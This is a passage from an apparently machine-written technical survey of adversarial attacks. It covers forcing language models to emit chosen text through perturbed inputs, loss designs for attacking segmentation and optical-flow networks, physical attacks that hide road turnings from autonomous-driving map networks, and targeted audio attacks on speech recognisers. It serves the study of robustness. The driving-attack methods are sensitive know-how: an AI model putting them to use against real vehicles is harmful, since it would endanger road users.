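Fort's summary gives a resistance of about 16 to 25, which fits the Pythia models but not the others. Phi-1's vectors are as long as Pythia-1.4B's, but an attacker controls only a third as many tokens with each vector.

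Replacing input tokens gives an attacker much less control than changing their vectors. In Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace about eight tokens to force a single output token. The token attack was more efficient per bit, with a resistance of 8.3, but each token gives the attacker only about 16 bits to control.

Fort set no limit on the size of the perturbation and left norm-limited attacks to future work. The law therefore describes how control grows with the number of input values an attacker can change, but it does not predict how much control a budget of 8/255 would allow.

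### Later tests of the law

Two later studies support the linear growth but not a universal resistance. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained input vectors to make a language model reproduce a given text, and measured the longest text it could reproduce with more than 99% of the tokens right. With random words, one vector could encode 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 70 and 128. In Pythia-160M, it could encode 65, compared with Fort's 36.

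Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, though less closely in Llama-3.2-1B. In that model, one vector held 512 tokens from books and 16 vectors held 7,168, less than the 8,192 that exact proportion would give.

Newer models were easier to control. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B could in theory encode about 1,931 tokens, but with random words it held 316. That is a resistance of about 6 by Fort's definition. The true resistance may be somewhat higher, because random words are easier to encode than random tokens.

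Kuratov and colleagues also found that the limit depends on how predictable a text is to the model, not on its length. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B held 1,568 tokens of text from books but only 792 tokens of random words. This suggests that a structured target is easier to reach when its parts follow naturally from one another, because an attacker would have to force only the parts the model would not have produced anyway. None of these studies tested this.

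Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved an upper limit by counting. Suppose a model can distinguish at most K values for each of the d numbers in a vector. Then m vectors allow at most K^(dm) different inputs, and each input produces one output if the model always picks its most likely token. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵗ sequences of length t. Some of them must be out of reach once Vᵗ exceeds K^(dm), which happens when

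t > m · d · log K / log V

This limit applies to every optimiser and grows linearly with m. Beyond it, the largest share of sequences that could be reachable shrinks by a factor of V with each extra token.

In their experiments, success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply. For one model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, that length grew almost exactly linearly as the number of vectors increased from one to five. Across the seven models where they compared theory with experiment, the basic theoretical limit was about 8 to 20 times higher than the measured one. A more detailed estimate of how models use their vectors narrowed the gap to between 5 and 11 times. Some of the remaining gap could come from the optimiser failing to find working inputs that exist. Meyer and colleagues expect their analysis could extend to Fort's attack, but they did not work this out.

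### One perturbation for many frames

An attacker who adds the same perturbation to every frame of a video has to control many outputs with one pattern. Under Fort's law, sharing a perturbation among n texts divides the control available for each text by n. One vector in Pythia-1.4B controls about 128 tokens of a single text, or about 16 tokens in each of eight texts.

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023), an earlier study of images, added one perturbation to many pictures and tried to give each picture its own randomly chosen label out of 1,000. The attack produced every intended label for batches of up to about 160 pictures. The perturbations were well above the usual budget of 8/255, so the result shows how many outputs one perturbation can control when it does not have to be faint. The attack missed some pictures in larger batches. Fort suggests this was partly because optimizing the averaged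 loss kept improving the results for pictures that already had their intended labels.

Neither study used video, so applying their findings to video frames is an inference. Unlike a set of unrelated pictures, neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Fort could also attack noisy copies of a single picture as if they were separate pictures, but only when the noise was large enough.

The two-output example suggests why similarity between frames matters. Let y₁ and y₂ now be the same output, such as a steering angle, in two frames. Input a changes the output in the same direction in both frames, and b changes it in opposite directions. An attacker can raise the output to 2 in both frames, but can only reach 1 in one frame and −1 in the other. If the frames are more alike, say with outputs 2a + 0.1b and 2a − 0.1b, the attacker can still reach 2 in both, but can only reach 0.1 in one and −0.1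 in the other.

This fits Dai and colleagues' success in pushing a robot's action towards a constant value. A shared perturbation should work worst when the attacker needs very different outputs from frames that look almost the same. Using a new perturbation for each frame would avoid the conflict, but the attacker would have to compute each one while the system runs.

Judging by bit counts alone, one perturbation shared across all frames could still control a model's outputs over a long video. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 possible values for each of the 150,528 numbers, or about 615,000 bits. Specifying seven action values of 8 bits each for 1,000 frames takes 56,000 bits. But 615,000 bits is an upper limit, and attacks on language models achieve far less control than the equivalent limit would allow. In a closed loop, the attacker also has to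 choose the perturbation before knowing exactly which frames the camera will record.

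## Why does adding up the errors leave parts of the target unmet?

PGD may settle on a perturbation that changes only some of the outputs, even when another small perturbation could change all of them as the attacker wants. In tasks with an output for every pixel, the cause is often the attack loss, which adds up the errors at all the pixels. This total can be very high while the outputs for part of the picture are still correct.

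Most of the evidence comes from semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image. Researchers usually score it by mean overlap, also called mean intersection over union. For each label, they divide the number of pixels that carry it in both the predicted and the true map by the number that carry it in at least one. If a scene has 100 car pixels, and the network finds 80 of them but also labels 20 road pixels as car, the overlap for cars is 80/120, or 67%. The score is the average over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. An untargeted attacker tries to reduce this score to zero.

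For optical flow, the usual error is the distance, in pixels, between the tips of the predicted arrow and the intended one.

### How wrong pixels outweigh correct ones

In an untargeted attack on a segmentation network, plain PGD maximises the summed cross-entropy loss:

L = Σᵢ −log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the correct label of pixel i. This loss has no upper limit. As pᵢ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the loss at that pixel rises from 2.3 to 4.6 to 6.9. If there are only two labels, the network already misclassifies the pixel at pᵢ = 0.1.

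The gradient makes this worse because the most badly misclassified pixels have the most influence on the attack's next step, as Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) point out in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. If p is the probability the network gives to a pixel's correct label, a small rise in that label's score changes the loss at a rate of −(1 − p). The size of this gradient is about 0.01 when the network is 99% sure of the correct label, and 0.99 when it is only 1% sure. This weighting does no harm in ordinary classification, where the attack is over once the single label is wrong.

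In a simple example, an image has three pixels, each with two possible labels. A pixel's gap is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score, so a pixel with a negative gap is misclassified. The correct label's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). The attacker can shift one input element by up to 1.5 in either direction.

| Pixel | Gap | Probability of correct label | Change in gap per unit of input | Contribution to the gradient |
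|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0.02 | −1 | +0.98 |
| B | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | +0.95 |
| C | +2 | 0.88 | +2 | −0.24 |

Each contribution is −(1 − p) times the change in the gap. The contributions add up to +1.70, so PGD raises the input. This makes A and B more wrong and C more firmly correct.

| Input shift | Gaps of A, B and C | Wrong pixels | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4, −3, +2 | 2 | 7.2 |
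| +1.5 | −5.5, −4.5, +5 | 2 | 10.0 |
| −1.5 | −2.5, −1.5, −1 | 3 | 5.6 |

A shift of −1.5 would make all three pixels wrong, but its summed loss is the lowest in the table. PGD goes to +1.5 from every starting point in the range, and a better optimiser would too, because the loss is highest there. In the earlier two-output example, the good and bad solutions had the same summed loss, but here the bad solution has the higher one.

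Agnihotri and colleagues show an example in a photograph. PGD gave most of the picture a single label that was already present in it, so the region where that label was true stayed correctly labeled.

### What the sign throws away

PGD keeps only the sign of the summed gradient, so in the example it would take the same full step if the total were +0.01 instead of +1.70. An element therefore moves as far when the pixels' gradients nearly cancel as when they all have the same sign.

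The attack would miss pixel C even without taking the sign, because the total is positive either way. In a real image, taking the sign can even help the attacker. If some input elements affect only C, the sign turns C's small gradient on them into a full step. C is outweighed only on the elements it shares with pixels that have larger gradients.

Taking the sign of the gradient also makes the overall scale of the loss irrelevant, as *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) notes. Multiplying every pixel's loss by ten leaves the update unchanged, so a remedy has to change how much the pixels count relative to one another.

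### Separate weights for correct and wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues designed for segmentation, splits the sum into two parts:

L = (1 − λ) · Σ(correct pixels) Lⱼ + λ · Σ(wrong pixels) Lₖ

In an attack of T steps, the weight at step t is λ = (t − 1)/2T. It starts at zero, so only the correctly classified pixels count, and ends just below one half, where the two groups count almost equally and SegPGD is nearly the same as plain PGD.

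If λ stays at zero, the attack ignores the wrong pixels throughout, so a later step can make them correct again. Gu and colleagues found that small fixed values such as 0.1 or 0.3 do not always help either, for a similar reason. They therefore let λ grow, and found that logarithmic and exponential schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

The three-pixel example shows that this schedule can also do harm. SegPGD first lowers the input, because only C counts, and C becomes wrong once the input passes −1. Near that point, C pulls the input down with a strength of 1.0 while it is correct, and A and B together pull it up with a strength of 1.83. At first λ is small, so C has the stronger weighted pull whenever it is correct, and the input hovers around −1. Once λ exceeds 0.35, at step 72 of 100, A and B have the stronger weighted pull even when C is correct. The input then climbs to +1.5,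 and C ends up correct. An attacker can avoid this by saving the image from whichever step has the most wrong pixels.

### Smooth weights

CosPGD, the attack of Agnihotri and colleagues, replaces the two groups with a weight that varies smoothly from pixel to pixel:

L = Σᵢ cᵢ · Lᵢ

The weight cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the network's probabilities for pixel i and a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for all others. It is close to 1 when the network is confident and correct, and close to 0 when it is confident and wrong. Like Houdini's loss, CosPGD's loss multiplies an error by a smooth measure of the network's answer. CosPGD needs no schedule, because a wrong pixel regains weight as its prediction moves back towards the correct label.

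For a targeted attack, the weight becomes 1 − cᵢ, where cᵢ now measures similarity to the attacker's target. This gives almost no weight to pixels that have already reached the target and most of the weight to the rest.

Croce and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the loss to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, so badly wrong pixels automatically contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The table shows what each method does at the starting point of the three-pixel example. The CosPGD calculation holds the weights fixed while taking the gradient.

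| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | +0.98 | +0.95 | −0.24 | +1.70 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| CosPGD | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Jensen–Shannon | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.08 | +0.03 |

CosPGD lowers the input to −1.5 and makes all three pixels wrong. The Jensen–Shannon loss cuts the gradients from A and B by more than 90%, but it also shrinks the gradient from C, and the sum stays just above zero. PGD uses only the sign of that sum, so it still takes a full step in the wrong direction. Down-weighting wrong pixels makes this kind of failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

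Optical flow has no label probabilities to compare, so Agnihotri and colleagues pass the two components of each arrow through the softmax function, which turns them into two positive shares that add up to 1, and do the same with the target arrow. Softmax depends only on the difference between the components, so a target of no motion, (0, 0), and an arrow of (10, 10) both give the shares ½ and ½. By the published formula, that pixel gets a weight of zero although its arrow is about 14 pixels from the target. Arrows with exactly equal components should be rare.

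### A multiplier for every pixel

*Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) introduces ALMA prox, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify the pixels, instead of maximizing total error within a fixed perturbation limit. It treats each pixel as a separate constraint, so a street photograph of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has more than two million constraints.

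Each pixel's constraint has its own multiplier, which sets how much that pixel influences the attack. The multiplier grows while the pixel is correct and shrinks once it is wrong. With the gradients of the three-pixel example, the update would favor C once its multiplier was about eight times those of A and B. The weights therefore depend on how each pixel has responded so far, whereas SegPGD's weights depend on a schedule and CosPGD's on the current prediction.

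In each iteration, ALMA prox takes a gradient step on the weighted constraints, then shrinks the perturbation by clipping every element at a common level β. PGD also clips, but at a budget fixed in advance. ALMA prox recomputes β at each iteration to balance shrinking the perturbation against staying close to the result of the gradient step.

Some pixels may be impossible to change, and their multipliers would keep growing and increase the size of the perturbation. Rony and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful when 99% of the pixels are wrong, and their method gradually drops the hardest constraints until it ignores 1% of them. In the street photograph, 1% is about 21,000 pixels, enough to leave a small object intact.

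On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, ALMA prox needed an average perturbation of less than 1/255 for every network tested. Croce and colleagues later compared it with their own attacks on 160 images. The attacks did about equally well on an undefended network. On a network trained to resist attack, ALMA prox with a perturbation budget of 32/255 failed to reach the 99% mark on 77% of the images. An adaptive version of PGD that counts only the pixels the network still classifies correctly reached it on all of them.

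### How much the weights gain

Agnihotri and colleagues tested their attack on DeepLabV3, a segmentation network, using the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs whose pixels are labeled as background or one of 20 kinds of object. The budget was 8/255 and the step size was 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Without an attack, the network's mean overlap was about 76%. APGD in the table is a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically.

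| Attack | 3 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.69% | 7.02% | 6.79% | 7.01% |
| APGD | 13.74% | 6.50% | 5.30% | 5.14% |
| SegPGD | 6.76% | 3.84% | 2.69% | 2.15% |
| CosPGD | 4.44% | 0.69% | 0.08% | 0.005% |

Plain PGD gains almost nothing after the first ten steps, as one would expect if further steps mostly raise the loss at pixels that are already wrong. Adapting the step size helps a little, but changing the pixel weights in the loss helps much more and adds almost no running time.

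The size of PGD's disadvantage is less certain because published PGD results differ. Gu and colleagues ran 100 steps of plain PGD on DeepLabV3 with the same dataset, budget and step size, and brought the overlap down to 2.85% instead of 7.01%. That difference is almost as large as the gap between PGD and SegPGD in the table, and it may come from using separately trained copies of the network. On PSPNet, another segmentation network, the two groups got similar results, 3.37% and 3.72%.

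Plain PGD leaves even less overlap on other datasets. Gu and colleagues used it to reduce DeepLabV3's overlap to 0.44% on Cityscapes. On ADE20K, which has 150 labels, Agnihotri and colleagues reduced the SegFormer network's overlap to 0.20% with PGD and 0.00% with CosPGD. The choice of attack matters more on ADE20K when the budget is small. At 2/255, PGD left an overlap of 3.3% and CosPGD left 1.4%.

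Networks trained on adversarial examples are harder to attack, and an attack with too few steps can make them look more robust than they are. In one case from Gu and colleagues, a PSPNet trained this way on Cityscapes kept an overlap of 28.79% after 10 steps of plain PGD but only 3.95% after 100.

The ranking of SegPGD and CosPGD also changes on such networks. In tests by Croce and colleagues, SegPGD matched or beat CosPGD in all 18 combinations of network and budget. But their CosPGD used the sigmoid function, applied to each label's score separately, instead of the softmax in the published method. Agnihotri and colleagues then ran both versions of CosPGD on one of Croce and colleagues' robust networks, using APGD for every attack. The table gives the mean overlap at a budget of 12/255.

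| Attack | 10 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD with softmax | 21.5% | 14.8% | 12.7% |
| CosPGD with sigmoid | 31.9% | 24.4% | 21.1% |
| SegPGD | 22.2% | 16.1% | 11.3% |

The sigmoid accounts for most of CosPGD's poor results. With the softmax, CosPGD does slightly better than SegPGD when there are few steps and slightly worse at 300 steps.

### Combining attacks

Since no weighting is best in every case, Croce and colleagues combined three attacks into an ensemble called SEA. The first uses the Jensen–Shannon loss. The second uses masked cross-entropy, which leaves out every pixel that is already misclassified. The third also leaves out those pixels, but divides each remaining pixel's loss by the number of pixels with that label in the training images, so that rare labels count for more. SEA runs all three on every image and uses whichever result does the most damage.

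All three attacks use APGD with a shrinking perturbation budget. They run 30% of their steps at twice the allowed budget, 30% at one and a half times, and the rest at the allowed budget, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller budget each time it shrinks. Croce and colleagues introduced this method after noticing that attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. With the same total number of steps, the method beat both a single long run and several restarts in almost every case.

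On the robust network for PASCAL VOC, the best loss function depended on the budget. The table shows the mean overlap after 300 steps.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 64.8% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 64.9% | 41.3% | 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 65.9% | 40.6% | 10.3% |
| Masked, balanced by label | 67.4% | 38.4% | 6.7% |
| SEA | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |

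Croce and colleagues suggest that an attack with a large budget pushes misclassified pixels so far from the correct label that they rarely return to it, so a mask can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many misclassified pixels are only just wrong, and ignoring them may let them become correct again.

### Does a better-tuned PGD close the gap?

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) test this question most directly in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. They kept the plain summed cross-entropy loss but replaced PGD's signed step with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each input element. They ran this attack for 200 steps with a budget of 8/255, alongside nine others, including four from an earlier version of SEA. They did not include CosPGD, but they added their own attack that minimises a cosine similarity directly.

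The table shows some of their results for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. They calculated the overlap for each image and then averaged over images. The last two columns are for networks trained entirely on adversarial examples made with PGD or SegPGD.

| Attack | No defence | Trained with PGD | Trained with SegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy with Adam | 1.39% | 20.66% | 23.11% |
| Cosine similarity with Adam | 0.00% | 22.58% | 25.40% |
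| Jensen–Shannon, from SEA | 0.67% | 17.15% | 25.14% |
| SegPGD's loss, from SEA | 1.73% | 17.74% | 25.48% |
| ALMA prox, clipped to the budget | 1.87% | 30.86% | 30.53% |
| Best of ten attacks for each image | 0.00% | 15.86% | 21.82% |

With a better optimiser, the plain sum was the strongest single attack on the network trained with SegPGD, and it beat SegPGD's own loss on the undefended network. But it was clearly weaker than the Jensen–Shannon loss on the network trained with PGD. A better optimiser can therefore make up for the summed loss's weakness on some networks but not on others. The clipping probably makes ALMA prox less effective, because ALMA prox doesn't aim for a fixed budget.

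Halmosi and colleagues also found that attacks on robust networks often deleted small objects completely, such as birds in the distance, while large ones kept much of their shape, so small regions don't always survive an attack. Croce and colleagues measured an overlap of 32.8% for one of their networks under attack when they pooled the pixels of all images before calculating the score, but only 13.2% when they scored each image separately. Pooling hides the loss of small objects because large ones supply most of the pixels.

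The two findings are compatible, because both the network and the attack loss affect which parts of a map survive. In the photograph that Agnihotri and colleagues describe, the surviving region was safe because PGD had spread that region's true label over the rest of the picture. Halmosi and colleagues suggest that a robust network may instead have learned to protect large objects at the expense of small ones.

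### Fitting a chosen motion field

Nearly all these segmentation results are for untargeted attacks. The optical-flow tests are closer to attacks on a structured target, because the attacker wants one particular flow map. Agnihotri and colleagues ran their zero-motion attack on RAFT, an optical-flow network. The table gives the average distance to the target, in pixels, on driving scenes from the KITTI 2015 dataset.

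| Attack | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20.7 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| CosPGD | 20.6 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

The attacks perform equally well at first, but CosPGD does better as more pixels approach the target. In one scene, the outline of a moving car and the trunk of a tree were still visible in the flow map after 40 steps of PGD, while CosPGD removed both. Even so, an average distance of 4.8 pixels from the target is far too large for the scene to register as still.

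Summing the errors can misdirect the attack. If the loss at each pixel is the plain distance to the target, a pixel that is 0.1 pixels away contributes a gradient of the same size as one that is 30 away, so many pixels that are nearly right can outweigh a few that are far off. An unlimited loss can't be the reason here, since the distance to a target can't fall below zero.

An attack can also improve on PGD for optical flow without weighting pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues compared CosPGD with PCFA, an attack that Schmalfuss and colleagues built for optical flow. PCFA minimises the average distance to the target, with every pixel counted equally. The two attacks performed about equally well across four flow networks when each ran for 20 steps under a limit on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm.

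## What if the target counts only as a whole, like a connected road or a sentence?

Giving more weight to pixels that an attack has not yet changed helps when every extra pixel brings the attacker closer to the goal. Some goals allow no partial success. A car cannot follow a road with a gap in it, and a voice command with one wrong word may do nothing. The sum of errors can then be very low even though the attack has failed.

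### How one pixel can break a road

Suppose a satellite image shows a road that is one pixel wide and 100 pixels long. If a network misses one pixel in the middle, it has labelled 99% of the road correctly but cut it in two. An attacker can therefore break the road by making the network mislabel one pixel, whichever is easiest, but must make it mislabel 100 pixels to add a false road of the same length.

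In *DTU-Net*, Lin, Zepf and colleagues (2022) call a wrongly broken line a false split and a wrong join a missed split. Bridges can cause wrong joins even when every pixel is labelled correctly, because two roads that cross at different heights touch in the image. In *LineGraph2Road*, Wei, Jing and colleagues (2026) therefore predict the connections between points on the road separately from the pixel labels. One of their measures, APLS, compares the lengths of routes through the predicted and true networks.

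### What connectivity losses measure

Researchers who train networks to trace roads, blood vessels or cracks have developed several losses that take connections into account. One of them, clDice, thins the true and predicted shapes to centrelines one pixel wide, then measures how much of each centreline lies inside the other shape. The table compares two errors on a road 10 pixels wide and 100 pixels long.

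| Error | Wrong pixels | Share of true centreline missed | Road still connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road one pixel too narrow on each side | 200 of 1,000 | 0% | yes |
| Gap one pixel long across the whole road | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | no |

Counting pixels makes the harmless error look 20 times worse than the gap. Centreline overlap penalises only the gap, but the score drops just slightly, from 1 to 0.995, so a disconnected prediction can still score well.

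Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TMAL*, found that a network trained with clDice had a centreline overlap of 0.82 on DRIVE, a set of retinal photographs, compared with 0.78 for a standard U-Net. But its number of separate pieces was off by 513 on average, compared with 446 for the U-Net.

Another approach predicts links between neighbouring pixels. A link's target value is 1 if both pixels belong to the road and 0 otherwise. Removing one pixel from the middle of the one-pixel-wide road breaks two of its 99 links, so a plain sum over links also changes little. Han and colleagues give links in thin parts more weight and add links between pixels that are two apart. Their network reduced the error in the number of pieces to 24.5. But its error in the number of loops was 21, compared with 6 for the U-Net, so it may have closed some gaps that should have stayed open.

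Counting the pieces directly gives no useful gradient, because the count changes in jumps. Persistent homology avoids this by gradually lowering a threshold and recording when pieces and loops appear and disappear. *Universal Vessel Segmentation for Multi-Modality Retinal Images* (2025) uses it for blood vessels. Suppose 99 road pixels have a probability of 0.9 and one in the middle has 0.4. Two pieces appear at a threshold of 0.9 and merge at 0.4. A loss can then raise or lower this merging threshold, which depends on the middle pixel.

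These losses have weaknesses that could also affect an attack. *Topology-Preserving Image Segmentation with Spatial-Aware Persistent Feature Matching* (2024) criticises an earlier loss whose gradient comes from only one pair of pieces or loops at a time. It also reports that clDice sometimes converged badly on images of cracks. Lin and colleagues could not get clDice to converge on ultrasound images with the recommended settings. Newer losses may do better. The one in *ContextLoss* (2025) repaired 44% more missed connections than clDice on one set of retinal images.

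Matching the number of pieces and loops is not enough either. Lin and colleagues show a prediction that has both counts right even though it misses the real loop and contains a false one elsewhere. An attacker who optimised only the counts could therefore get them right with roads in the wrong places.

All these studies train networks, and no published attack seems to use a connectivity loss. It is therefore unknown whether such a loss would let PGD add a connected false road where a summed loss fails.

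### Adding a false boundary to a car's map

Some driving systems map the road while the car is moving. MapTR, a widely used network for this, takes images from six cameras and outputs road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Each is a line of linked points with a confidence score, and the car's planner uses the lines to choose a path.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether PGD could remove real boundaries from MapTR's output or add false ones. For each goal, it used 100 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. The pixel budget was 0.1, or about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

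They compared this with their own attack, MIRAGE, which also takes signed gradient steps and clips the result. MIRAGE applies the steps to the internal code of an image generator trained on driving scenes. The generator turns the altered code into new camera images, in which the changes look like shadows or wet patches on the road. In the table, a false stop means the planner stopped more than 5 metres short of its goal or moved more than 3.5 metres sideways from its original path.

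| Attack | Change in boundaries per scene when removing | Change when adding | False stops when adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | −5.9 | −1.8 | 25% |
| MIRAGE | −4.7 | +1.9 | 33% |

PGD on pixels was better at removing boundaries, but using it to add one lowered the total. Wang and colleagues conclude that pixel noise disrupts existing detections without forming the coherent shape of a new boundary. Since both attacks use PGD's update rule, the rule alone cannot explain the difference, which also depends on what the attacker perturbs.

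However, counting boundaries is a poor way to test whether the intended one appeared. The loss that Wang and colleagues describe for adding a boundary also suppresses competing detections, so an attack could create the chosen boundary and still lower the total. The gap in false stops is also much smaller than the gap in boundary counts.

### Why a damaged boundary comes back

MapTR shares information between the lines it predicts, so a clear view of one side of the road affects where it draws the other. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that this biases the network towards symmetrical roads. Of 100 scenes where one side of the road turned off while the other ran straight, MapTR drew about a third as symmetrical even without an attack, and another network, VectorMapNet, drew 60 that way. The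 training data probably contributes, since only 2,471 of its 10,305 scenes were asymmetrical.

Lou and colleagues used this bias to hide turnings. Their target was the straight boundary on the opposite side of the road, shifted by the road's width. They then used PGD to optimise a pattern on a roadside board, 3 metres wide and 2 metres high, to bring the predicted boundary closer to this target. The loss was the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each point on one line to the nearest point on the other. They also searched for a good position for the board, concentrating on places that would appear close to the start of the turning in camera images.

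The planner could not reach at least one of its goals in 27% of scenes without an attack and 44% with one. Two simpler searches, which ignored the shape of the road, raised this to only 33% and 34%. They had the same limit of 400 queries to the network and could also use PGD to optimise the pattern, so most of the gain came from choosing the position well.

Lou and colleagues also tried to make a turning appear too early, which was harder. On a real car, a printed board hid the turning in seven of eight scenes, including one that the network sometimes got wrong without the board. The board made the turning appear early in only two of eight. The boundary that supports an early turn is further from the car and gives the network a weaker cue. As with predictable text in language models, a target seems easier to reach if the network already tends to produce it.

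The links between boundaries can also protect the map. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a single bright light failed to hide a turning. A side road has two curved edges, and the light obscured only one, so the network could still reconstruct the turning from the other. Hu and colleagues call this cross-boundary compensation and argue that repositioning a single light cannot prevent it, because no one position covers both edges.

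The TwinIR attack uses up to two near-infrared lights. It tries the first light at different positions along the boundary that the attacker wants to change and keeps the best one. Then it tries a second light on the boundary that reveals the road's true shape, and keeps that light only if it lowers the loss further. The straight boundary on the far side stays visible because it supports the false shape. For an early turn, that straight boundary instead reveals where the real turning starts, so the second light goes there.

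For scenes where the attack hides a turning, the table gives the share with an unreachable goal. For scenes where it creates an early turn, the table gives the share with a planned path that crosses the real edge of the road.

| Network | Unreachable goal: no attack | One light | TwinIR | Unsafe path: no attack | One light | TwinIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGMap | 26% | 40% | 51% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
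| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 55% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
| DAMap | 26% | 41% | 53% | 14% | 25% | 33% |

TwinIR did better in every case, and its gain was larger for hiding turnings. The single light in this comparison appears to be the visible flashlight from the earlier study, so the different kind of light may explain part of the gain.

TwinIR does not use gradients, so these results are more about map networks than about PGD. Compensation should mainly limit attacks confined to one place, such as a board or a light. PGD on the whole image can change the pixels that show both boundaries, and the gradient of a loss on one boundary already includes the influence of the other.

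### From audio frames to a sentence

With speech, the attacker also has to decide when each letter should occur. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recogniser that divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a blank symbol. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn an alignment into text, the recogniser merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Over three frames, five alignments spell "no": nno, noo, no-, n-o and -no, where the dash is the blank.

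The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its alignments. Speech researchers train such networks with the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, the negative logarithm of this sum. Searching every possible text for the most probable one would take too long, so recognisers use shortcuts such as greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame, and beam search, which follows several promising alignments at once.

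Because of these shortcuts, decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each frame "a" has probability 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The probabilities of the alignments aa, a- and -a add up to 0.64, so "a" is the most probable text. But greedy decoding chooses the blank twice and outputs nothing.

An attack can also succeed at a fairly high loss. In one of Carlini and Wagner's examples, the model output the target phrase once the CTC loss fell below 10. A loss of 10 means the phrase has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but it only has to be more probable than any other text.

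### Houdini and the true error

Cisse and colleagues also used Houdini, their loss for pose estimation, against a speech recogniser. It multiplies the true error by a probability:

L = P( γ > g(y) − g(ŷ) ) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct answer, ŷ is the network's answer, and g is the score the network gives to each. The number γ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true error ℓ could be the share of wrong words in a transcript.

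Suppose half the words are wrong and the correct transcript scores 1 point below the network's answer. The probability is 0.84, so the loss is 0.42. If the gap grows to 3 points, the loss rises to almost 0.5, which is the true error and the most the loss can reach. The gradient with respect to the scores becomes about 55 times smaller, so the attack gains little by making a wrong answer more certain.

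The true error ℓ may matter less than the formula suggests. In an attack on one sentence, ℓ multiplies the whole gradient, and an update that keeps only the sign discards that factor. The direction of the step depends only on raising the score of one rival answer and lowering the score of the correct one. In their untargeted speech tests, Cisse and colleagues used "Forty Two" as the rival for every recording. Attacking the CTC loss only lowers the probability of the correct transcript, with no particular replacement. Some of Houdini's advantage may therefore come from having a specific rival.

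That advantage was large in untargeted speech attacks. At the smallest of four budgets, Houdini caused 2.3 times as many word errors and 1.8 times as many character errors as the CTC loss.

The results for images are more mixed. The table shows the size of the perturbation (the root mean square change per pixel) when the attack was halfway to its goal and when it ended. Halfway means that 50% of joints are correct in pose estimation, or that mean overlap has changed by 50% in segmentation. The usual loss is the one used to train the network.

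| Task and goal | Usual loss, halfway | Houdini, halfway | Usual loss, end | Houdini, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted | 0.0048 | 0.0037 | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted | 0.0050 | 0.0049 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted | 0.0037 | 0.0026 | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Segmentation, targeted | 0.0074 | 0.0054 | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini needed clearly smaller perturbations for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, it helped little with poses, and its early advantage in segmentation was gone by the end. Cisse and colleagues could still impose chosen segmentation maps, including one in the shape of a cartoon character.

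Targeted speech attacks came close only when the target sounded like the original recording. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the recogniser returned "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the recording, the recogniser often returned text that did not resemble the target.

### Fixing the alignment first

A few months later, Carlini and Wagner got DeepSpeech to output any phrase they chose, and counted only exact matches as successes. They used 100 recordings, with ten randomly chosen target phrases for each. Their first attack minimised

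‖δ‖² + c · CTC(x + δ, t)

where x is the recording, δ the perturbation, t the target phrase and c a constant that balances the two terms. A separate limit applied to the largest change in any one sound sample. Each time the attack succeeded, they lowered this limit and continued until they could find no further solution.

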